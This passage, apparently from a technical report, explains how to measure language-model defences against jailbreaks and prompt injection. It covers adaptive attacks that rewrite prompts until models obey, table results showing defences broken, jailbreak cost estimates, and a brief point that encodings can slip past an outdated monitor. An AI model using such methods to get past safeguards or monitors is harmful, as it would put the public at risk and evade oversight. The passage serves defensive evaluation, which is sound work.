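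Any additional training can change a model's behaviour, so Meng and colleagues picked four cases in which a risk had increased and gave the original models a similar amount of harmless training. This did not reproduce the increases. In several cases, they found groups of artificial neurons that affected both the risk the defence was meant to reduce and the risk that had increased. Restoring these neurons' original activity removed part of the increase. Blocking direct changes to them during training offset at least 35% of the increase in each of five cases, while the intended protection remained.

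These results are some evidence that a safety update can strengthen a model against one class of jailbreak and weaken it against another. They do not prove it, because the study compared broad risks such as toxic text, biased answers and privacy leaks, not classes of jailbreak such as role-play and encoding. One of the study's nine measures is the refusal of harmless requests, so some of the recorded side effects may be excessive caution.

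Researchers who work on image classifiers met the same problem years earlier and understand it better. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed in 2019 that training a classifier to withstand one kind of alteration, such as a tiny change to every pixel, can make it more vulnerable to another, such as a larger change to a few pixels or a slight rotation. They proved that some trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model, and found similar trade-offs on two standard image datasets. This happens because different alterations corrupt different features of an image. A classifier that learns to ignore the features one attacker can corrupt has to rely more on the rest, which another attacker may be able to corrupt.

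In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues described a related trade-off. A classifier that has learned to ignore small changes may also ignore ones that matter. They altered pictures of handwritten digits until people read a different number, and found that classifiers built to be robust often still gave the old label. Zephyr made roughly the opposite mistake when it reacted to a suffix that had no bearing on the question. Both errors come from training a system to respond to a change in form in a set way, whether or not the meaning has changed.

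The mathematics does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because it depends on an exact measure of how much an attacker has altered an image. No comparable measure exists for the distance between a plain request and a role-play version of it. The image results still give developers good reason to look for such trade-offs after every round of safety training, especially since Angioni and colleagues found that a training method meant to prevent regressions could leave many more images open to attack.

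### False alarms that block other people

If a defence blocks groups of similar queries, some attackers may try to make it block a group of ordinary ones. Sabolić and colleagues simulated this by mixing attack queries into a stream of real, harmless prompts from public collections. With 250 queries, or 0.1% of the traffic, the attacker raised the share of harmless prompts being blocked by 5.2 percentage points. The attacker could also choose a topic and make the system stop answering questions about it.

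Unlike most of the others, this demonstrated weakness clearly did not exist before the defence, because a filter that checks each query separately cannot block one user for what another has sent. Even without an attack, the grouping defence blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.35% for the simpler filter. The team built it from general-purpose models and did not test any company's real system, so the figures for a carefully tuned product could be much lower.

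If a defence lets one user's behaviour affect another's access, an attacker may be able to trigger it deliberately so that it blocks other users' harmless requests. Measuring only attack success would miss this problem, because the attacker doesn't need to get a harmful answer. The developer also has to measure how many harmless requests the defence blocks, both in ordinary use and while somebody is trying to trigger it.

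## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed suite contains attacks that people wrote before they saw the new system. If they all fail, the system resists those prompts, but an attacker whose prompt fails will write another. A developer who uses the confidence limit to call a class of attacks solved is assuming that future attacks will resemble a random sample from the suite, but an attacker keeps looking for the rare prompt that works.

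Results on a suite are even less informative if the developer used that suite to build the defence. A filter trained on the suite's role-play prompts may learn only their wording, yet block them all and so appear to stop role-play attacks in general. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

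A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that another person's AI agent will read. Its static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence would have looked excellent on that model. Much of the research on adaptive testing concerns prompt injection. Its success rates don't carry over to jailbreaks, but testers face the same difficulty, because in both cases an attacker can keep rewriting the text until the model obeys it.

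### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers learned this first from adversarial examples, the altered images that fool a classifier. Attackers usually find them by following the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker but left most or all of the underlying weakness in place. The team worked around the missing gradients and broke six completely and one partly.

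One of the seven, thermometer encoding, changes how the classifier represents the brightness of each pixel. Its developers combined it with training on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The tailored attack cut that to 30%, while a similar classifier trained on attacked images without the encoding kept 47%. The developers had trained and tested with a weak attack, which made the combination look better than the training alone.

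By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

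These failures also led researchers to agree on a minimum test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them works. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists more than 120 models, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which a stronger attack can lower.

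### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. Many went back to testing defences on old prompts or with unmodified attacks from other papers. Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

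The team used four families of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations, as attacks on image classifiers do. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that come closer to succeeding. Search methods use a model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising earlier prompts. In the fourth family, people write the attacks themselves. For each defence, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work, and it checked the successes by hand.

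The defences fall into four types. Some add instructions or markers to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and some filter text with a separate classifier. The remaining two defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel, for example, instructs a model to repeat a secret key while it reads a suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text as having hijacked the model.

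| Type | Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| | StruQ | – | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
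| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | – | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The static rates come from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and a dash marks a defence tested on a different benchmark. The team ran the AgentDojo tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. With no defence, Gemini's static rate was 30% and its adaptive rate was 100%. Most of the papers that proposed the twelve defences had reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's paper, for instance, reported 2%. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly jailbreak defences, so the direct evidence about jailbreaks comes mainly from those two.

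Results also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% (Spotlighting) and 81% with one. With 80 scenarios, the drop from 75% to 47% is too large to be chance. Nasr and colleagues say defences of this kind make a system no more robust, which fits their results for the other models better than those for this one. They expect a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

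The search attack could send up to 800 queries in each scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. When it succeeded, its first success came after a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample.

The team tested human attackers in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because only one of up to several hundred participants had to succeed in a scenario, while the search had only one run. The best participant who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

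### More tries and better tries

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a static test allows and can learn from the failures. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much this matters for AI agents doing 21 simulated jobs, such as reviewing code and answering support tickets. An attacking model tried to make the agent leak a secret, approve something it should reject or break some other rule. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the agent's earlier replies, while the agent started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

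Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests. Scoring only the attacker's first attempt would have given success rates of 0%, 0% and 1.0% against the three models. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. Attackers had won 3 contests after one round, 48 after five, 85 after ten and 108 after fifteen. The total was still rising when the contests ended, so the final rates are not the most an attacker could achieve with more rounds.

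In a smaller experiment on three of the jobs, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker that also had 15 attempts but started afresh each time won none, so learning from failure seems to matter a great deal.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) got a different result for jailbreaks in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They tested defences on two small open models with 300 harmful requests. They first sent each request once from a fixed benchmark, then let an attacking model write up to ten prompts for it. The self-reminder in the table tells the model to decline harmful requests. The layered defence combines this reminder with Spotlighting and has the model review its own answer.

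| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the attacker broke the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it knew only that each attempt had failed. With no defence, it succeeded on 72 and 70 respectively. Reading the replies made no statistically significant difference in either case, so most of the rise in successful attacks came from having more attempts.

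The two studies may disagree because they hid different information from the attacker. Jain and colleagues' attacker without a history couldn't see its own earlier prompts, so it may have kept trying the same idea. Bayoumi and colleagues hid only the replies, so their attacker could still move on to a new idea. The studies also used very different targets and tasks. Neither experiment included a control in which the attacker resent the same prompt, so some of the rise may be due to random variation in the answers.

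The Llama results matter most for someone choosing a defence. The fixed prompts showed no clear difference between the self-reminder and Spotlighting, but the adaptive attacker broke Spotlighting about twice as often as the self-reminder. The choice of attack can even reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that random character changes broke a self-checking defence on 3 of 100 requests and a filter on 16, while disguising the requests as computer code broke the self-checking defence on 67 and the filter on 13.

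### The case against adaptive tests

Adaptive tests take much more computation and time than static ones. Jain and colleagues' contests needed about 26,000 model calls and lasted nearly seven minutes each on average. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) calls running every adaptive attack on all 420 of its test cases prohibitively expensive, and uses 40 instead. Those 40 cases were already known to be vulnerable, so the adaptive attacks' success rates on them, which reach 50%, are hard to compare with the static attacks' rates on all 420. Testers who can run only part of a test suite should choose the cases at random.

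Adaptive testing takes a manageable amount of computing time for small models. Bayoumi and colleagues ran all eight of their main adaptive tests in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. A developer can also limit the computation by running a static suite on every new build as a regression check and saving the adaptive attacks for versions it plans to release.

Results are also hard to reproduce. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack on Qwen with a new random seed, the totals were identical, but about a quarter of the individual outcomes changed. In a more extreme case from Jain and colleagues, Opus failed to break Gemini in all five contests for one job, then succeeded in 10 of 15 in a later experiment. Scoring rules can also change. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for the same 945 contests, and the difference from the later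 version's rates matches 13 wins that don't meet its criterion.

Testers can partly address this by saving every prompt and replaying it. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of prompts three times against the model they had beaten, and 67% of the replays succeeded, so a regression check needs several replays of each saved attack. Replaying an attack doesn't repeat the search that found it, so testing the search takes several fresh runs.

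The objection that the result depends on the tester's skill is harder to answer. If an adaptive attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may be weak. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as the attacker, while GPT-5.4 won 17 against the same opponents in the same jobs. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have measured a success rate of 5.4% instead of 16.8%. Small changes to an attack can also decide the outcome. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that other researchers reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to an attack that the defence's developers had already tried.

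Human testers are no easier to standardise. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in front of it. PromptGuard only screens text, so it is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants chose how often to try, and some may have reused prompts that had worked in other challenges. The share of submissions that succeed is therefore a poor way to compare defences when participants choose their own effort.

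One remedy is to give the same testers equal time on both versions, in random order, and to use several attackers. Testers should also look for signs that an attack isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues list some for image classifiers, such as an attack that does no better when it has more freedom. In a few cases in *AutoDojo*, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, which is a similar warning sign. An attacker could always have used the static prompt, so a request should count as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Even with these precautions, an adaptive test gives much firmer evidence that a system is weak than that it is strong, because it can't prove that a better attacker would fail.

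Critics also object that testers have access that real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the filters' confidence scores, which a company can easily keep private, and their gradient attack needed a copy of the model. They defend this with an 1883 principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Their results for MELON suggest that knowing about the defence helps an attacker but isn't essential. The search succeeded 76% of the time on one model without information about the defence, and 95% with detailed information. The competition's participants didn't know which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

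Other kinds of access can matter more. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded 57% of the time when the agent started each round afresh and 31% when it remembered earlier rounds. The 57% figure is the relevant one if customers can always open a new conversation. A developer should test once with the access its customers have and once with full knowledge of the defence, and report the two results separately.

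Fixed budgets are more controversial. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, and Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of it to find out whether the defences could be broken at all. To learn which of two versions holds up better, however, a developer has to test both under the same limit. The developer can set a generous limit and report the attack's success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, as long as it doesn't claim that the system is safe beyond that limit. The number of attempts is only a rough measure of effort, and time and money may be more useful.

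### Recording an adaptive break

RobustBench's two figures are a good template for a class-by-class comparison. The developer keeps the static suite's results and adds a separate column for adaptive attacks, listing the attacker, access and budget beside it. In the invented example with three classes, the developer could choose 40 harmful requests per class, allow 50 attempts at each, and run the same attacker against both versions.

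| Class | Static successes, old → new | Requests broken adaptively, old → new | Verdict on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 36 → 8 of 80 | 36 → 34 of 40 | Stops known prompts, but the class is still open |
| Encoding | 9 → 19 of 60 | 22 → 33 of 40 | Worse on both tests |
| Multi-turn | 15 → 15 of 60 | 30 → 18 of 40 | Harder to break, but not solved |

On the static suite, the defence improved most against role-play, but the adaptive results suggest that the developer had mostly blocked particular prompts. The figures for each class are meaningful only if the attacker stays within that class, because an attacker who can switch from role-play to ciphers is testing the whole system. If a successful prompt combines several mechanisms, the developer should record it as a combination rather than count it against each class.

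When no adaptive attack succeeds on a class, the developer still needs to report an upper limit on the share of requests that could be broken. That limit depends on the number of requests tested, not the number of attempts on each. If all 50 attempts fail on each of 40 requests, the developer can at best rule out that the same attacker, with the same budget, would break more than about 7% of requests.

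Before calling a break new, the developer has to attack the old version just as hard. Replaying the successful prompt there isn't enough, because prompts tailored to one system often fail on others. In Bayoumi and colleagues' study, only 7% of the prompts that beat a defended Qwen worked when sent once to Llama behind the same defence. Two versions of one model may have more in common than Qwen and Llama, but even if a prompt fails on the old version, a slightly different one could work there. The developer should also run the attacker twice against the old version, since the rerun on Qwen implies that roughly one request in eight would look newly broken by chance.

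After recording a successful attack, the developer can add the prompt to the static suite to check that later versions still stop it. But variants of that prompt may work even if the defence blocks the original. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive test to a test set in machine learning, which loses its value once a developer has trained on it. After any change to the defence, the attacker needs another chance to adapt. Until then, the latest adaptive result applies only to the previous version.

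## Measuring the effort needed to break a system

Most defences eventually fail if attackers can keep adapting, so a developer needs to know how much work it takes to break them. A success rate doesn't help much when it is close to 0% or 100%. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model that refused all the harmful requests when asked plainly. Each attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, but the first took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time, the second 45 and the third 150.

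The 15-minute attack was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. If DeepSeek blocked it, an attacker who can write the system prompt would need 45 minutes instead, because blocking one class of attack raises the effort only to that of the next easiest class. An attacker who can only send ordinary messages can use just the first of the three attacks, so the same fix would hinder them much more.

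When attack success rates are near 0%, comparing two systems takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, a tester would need about 23,500 attempts against each system. With a few hundred attempts, both systems will probably score zero or close to it, even if an expert could break one in an hour and the other in a week.

### Counting tries, queries, hours and dollars

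The simplest alternative is to report the share of requests that an attacker breaks within one, ten or a hundred attempts. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that also runs public jailbreak contests, reports the rate for one attempt. For jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 49 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra and 12 against Neon.

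Some attempts are more likely to succeed than others, though. If the 1.4% comes from a few attacks that nearly always work and many that never do, repeating a failed attack gains nothing, but a different attack may work on the first try. A tester therefore has to measure the rest of the curve instead of calculating it from the first point.

Another measure is the number of breaks per thousand queries, which Cunningham and colleagues use for Anthropic's classifiers. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, the rate ranged from 3 for GPT-6.1 Terra to 114 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It depends heavily on who is attacking. A larger tally on the tracker has 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or about 28 per thousand, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Some of these were probably repeats of the same idea, so a developer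 who wants to count weaknesses has to group the breaks by mechanism first.

Time to first break predates most research on jailbreaks. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research used a version of it in their 2022 paper *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They trained a filter to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then timed how long contractors took to find one that it missed. After the team trained the filter on such failures, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. When contractors had software to help them search, it rose from 13 minutes to 26. The software made the searches much shorter, but the added training roughly doubled the time with or without it.

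An estimate of the effort needed to break a system has to include the time spent by testers who fail. Suppose five testers get ten hours each. One breaks the system after three hours, another after six, and the other three fail. Averaging the two successes gives 4.5 hours, which makes the system look much weaker than it is. A better estimate is the total time spent divided by the number of breaks, which is (3 + 6 + 30) ÷ 2 = 19.5 hours per break. The same calculation works for money or computing time.

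If nobody breaks the system, each measure gives only a lower limit on the effort needed. In the same way, *n* attempts that all fail rule out only success rates above about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Measure | With at least one break | With none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Success within *k* tries | Requests broken ÷ requests tested | At most 3 ÷ requests tested |
| Breaks per 1,000 queries | 1,000 × breaks ÷ queries | At most 3,000 ÷ queries |
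| Average time per break | Total hours ÷ breaks | At least total hours ÷ 3 |
| Average cost per break | Total spending ÷ breaks | At least total spending ÷ 3 |

The last three limits assume that breaks arrive at a steady rate, but attackers speed up when they learn from their failures, as they did in the contests Jain and colleagues ran, and slow down when they run out of ideas. The limits also grow with the amount of testing, so two systems' limits are comparable only if the testers worked equally hard on both. For example, a system that survives 300 hours of testing gets a limit of 100 hours per break, while an identical one that survives 30 hours gets a limit of 10.

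### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure the effort needed to jailbreak a model. Timm and colleagues screened 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations of 67 building blocks in two stages. They then tested those that passed on all 72 requests in a domain, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

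| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

A jailbreak appears in this table if it was universal in at least one of the five domains. The group's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the results when it describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The team found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

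The red-teamer's experience greatly improved the results. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tuned the combinations to any model, but had mostly left out building blocks that seldom work. A skilled attacker could therefore expect to need only one or two combinations against Grok, so $58 overstates their query costs. Random search still found the right weak points. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the random combinations tended to succeed most where the expert's did (a rank correlation of 0.93).

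The $58 and $278 are plain averages, total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks. Real attackers may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who tries random combinations until one works. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. In simplified form:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations per success × redundancy factor

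The number of attempts per combination is 8 + *s* × (103 − 8), where *s* is the average chance of passing the first test. A standard calculation gives 103 as the number of attempts needed to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with an 80% chance of accepting the better one and a 5% chance of accepting the worse. The number of combinations per success is the total number of combinations divided by the sum of their chances of passing both tests.

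Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents and the redundancy factor is 1.5. Of 1,000 combinations, 5% pass the first test, and the combinations' chances of passing both tests add up to 20. The attacker needs 12.75 attempts per combination on average and 50 combinations per success, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.5, or about $48. Skipping the first test would raise the expected cost to about $390.

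The redundancy factor increases the estimate when the successful jailbreaks share many building blocks. That is reasonable for counting independent weaknesses, but it doesn't fit the description of an attacker looking for one jailbreak. If 20 of 1,000 combinations work, a random search finds the first after about 48 tries on average, whether the 20 are nearly identical or completely different. Similarity matters more after a repair, because one fix may stop all 20 if they are versions of the same trick. The factor is therefore a better measure of how easily a developer could close the gaps than of how much effort the first break takes.

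The formula gives these estimates by domain:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The costs rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini if the attacker skips the screening. When Timm and colleagues varied the formula's other settings, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the models stayed the same.

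The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber was Grok's weakest domain by the plain average, at $24 per universal jailbreak, but the formula made it the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates, which would lower the average and raise the redundancy factor. A developer choosing which domain to repair first would pick cyber based on the average and chemistry based on the formula.

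### The $14,000 lower bound

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues report 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Such a bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend far less. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, that rules out a true success rate above about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 333 combinations on average, but about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100.

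The $14,200 figure is also hard to explain. It is the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, even though the formula includes the price and providers charge different prices. It is also the same whether attackers screen combinations on 8 requests or test every one on 103, although the second strategy should cost up to 13 times as much.

The random search against Grok 4.5 cost about $3,650 across all five domains, at $58 for each of 63 universal jailbreaks. Even if the team had spent all of that on biology, dividing by three would support a lower bound of only about $1,200 for that domain. The leaderboard provides solid evidence that Claude and GPT resisted 1,500 combinations, including hundreds that worked on other models. However, the "more than a hundredfold" difference in price is unreliable because it depends on a bound that the published formula does not reproduce.

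A bound also hides progress between model versions. The team found no universal jailbreaks for the earlier models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either, so the leaderboard can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's updates made their models harder or easier to break. To find out, a developer needs stronger attacks or has to compare how far the failed ones got, for example by counting the combinations that passed the first screening stage.

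### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

The update from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 brought both gains and losses. In biology, 10 of the 500 expert combinations were universal against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found at least as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, and random search found more overall.

The same combinations ran against both versions, so the biology result is ten fixes and no new breaks. By the exact version of McNemar's test, a split that uneven would have a probability of about 0.002 if the two versions were equally easy to break, or 0.02 after correcting for five domains and two kinds of search. The ten combinations used shared building blocks, so they are not independent evidence, but the improvement is probably real. For the other domains, the totals alone don't show how many new breaks there were.

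Grok 4.5 may still answer harmful biology requests under attack, even though no universal jailbreaks were found in biology. A combination has to work on 75% of the 72 requests to count as universal, so one that worked on 53 would fail, although 53 answers would be enough for some purposes. The judge also misses about a third of real jailbreaks in biology, which makes the threshold harder to reach. If it missed them evenly, even a combination that always worked would score only 67%. The ten successes against Grok 4.3 show that the misses are not that even. But if Grok 4.5 words its biology answers differently, the judge may miss more of them, which would explain part of the fall from ten universal jailbreaks to zero.

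The team also let Grok 4.5 write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, but Grok 4.3 only 8,192. This difference is unlikely to explain gains or losses on this scale, because fewer than 0.1% of answers showed signs of being cut off, and those had lost little.

A filter that covers only biology would produce a pattern like Grok's, though the results don't show what its developer changed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes extra monitoring models that protect against just one category of request and leave the others much more exposed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for in-scope biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

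### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute, known as AISI, measures how long its expert red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse, and the second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI doesn't name the systems or say that they came from the same developer, so the result is evidence that the best defences improved, but not that a particular product's did.

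The two times also measure different work. The experts broke the first system by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but they had to invent a new attack for the second. The ten minutes exclude the time somebody else spent discovering the weakness, and if the seven-hour attack became public, the next person might need only minutes to use it. The 40-fold rise therefore depends on what was public on the day of the test. It still matters to a developer, because blocking known attacks forces each new attacker to invent one.

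A single break time is also an imprecise measure. If two equally strong systems had the same constant chance of breaking in every minute, one would last at least ten times as long as the other in about 18% of pairs, and at least 40 times as long in about 5%. Davies reports a roughly tenfold difference between providers, with about 30 minutes for some recent models and five hours for others, and calls time a "pretty rough metric". Real break times may vary less than in this example, but a developer should have several testers attack each version before giving much weight to a difference in times.

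AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and kept finding them in 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes AISI finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some in only hours.

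Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Their attacks were all static, while AISI's experts could adapt theirs. If an expert's time cost $200 an hour, six hours would cost $1,200, far below the leaderboard's lower bound of $14,000. The comparison isn't exact, because FAR.AI tested the public versions, and OpenAI had changed its safeguards after AISI reported the jailbreaks. AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, and it expected more red-teaming of GPT-5.6 to find similar methods. This evidence suggests that the leaderboard's bound applies to only one way of searching for jailbreaks, and there is little reason to think that a skilled attacker would have to spend that much.

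More capable models have not been reliably harder to break. Using attacks from a public contest, AISI compared models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Investment in safeguards seems to matter much more. An upgrade can make a system easier to attack if the developer leaves an older monitor in place, because the attacker and the new model can use a language or encoding that the monitor can't interpret. A developer who upgrades the model should therefore measure again how long encoding attacks take, even if the defences have not changed.

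### What goes into the price

FAR.AI's dollar figures include only what the provider charges for using the model. If the provider halved its prices, the cost of a jailbreak would also halve, even if the safeguards stayed the same. A model that writes more for each answer would look safer because each failed attempt would cost more. When comparing two versions, a developer should use the same price per token for both, or report the number of queries alongside the cost.

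The figures don't include the labour of building the toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges this and describes them as a measure of difficulty, "not a price anyone would pay on a market". They also leave out the risk of getting caught. The random search's first screening stage alone sends each model 40,000 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and a provider that monitors its customers might well close the account before the search finished. Against such a provider, an attack that needs ten queries may be more dangerous than a cheaper one that needs thousands.

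Time is a similarly incomplete measure of effort. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack. Access also matters, since the slowest attack on DeepSeek required the attacker to write the start of the model's answer, which many products don't allow. Pay affects who takes part and how long they keep trying, so entrants in a contest with a large prize will probably find breaks that those in an unpaid one miss.

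Computing time avoids some of these problems because a program's effort doesn't depend on interest or pay. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At a dollar an hour, that would cost about $700,000. This total measures OpenAI's effort but doesn't show how well the model resisted. Calculating a cost per break would also require the number of distinct jailbreaks the search found, and the result would still depend on the quality of the search program.

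A developer comparing two versions can tolerate most of these gaps by testing both with the same people, tools and access. Ziegler's results with contractors suggest that the ratio between two times can stay fairly stable when the tools change, even though the times themselves do not. This helps establish whether the new version is harder to break, but not whether it is hard enough, because that depends on the real attacker's tools, skill and budget.

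### How much protection is enough

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that reasonable, up-to-date safeguards stop known or easily found versions of its listed attacks from reliably producing usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Other companies already use the defences needed to meet it, so Timm and colleagues regard failure as a sign that better engineering could have prevented the breaks. Passing shows much less, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model. The team acknowledges that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended systems, but excluded them because running them against every model and request would cost too much.

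Timm and colleagues also rate a system as weak if breaking it costs less than $500, moderate if it costs $500 to $5,000, and strong if it costs more. The rating depends on the assumed attacker. In chemistry, Grok 4.5 is weak against an attacker who screens combinations first and moderate against one who doesn't. In cyber, Gemini 3.1 Pro is moderate against the first attacker and strong against the second. A developer setting a release threshold should assume that attackers will screen, since screening takes no special skill.

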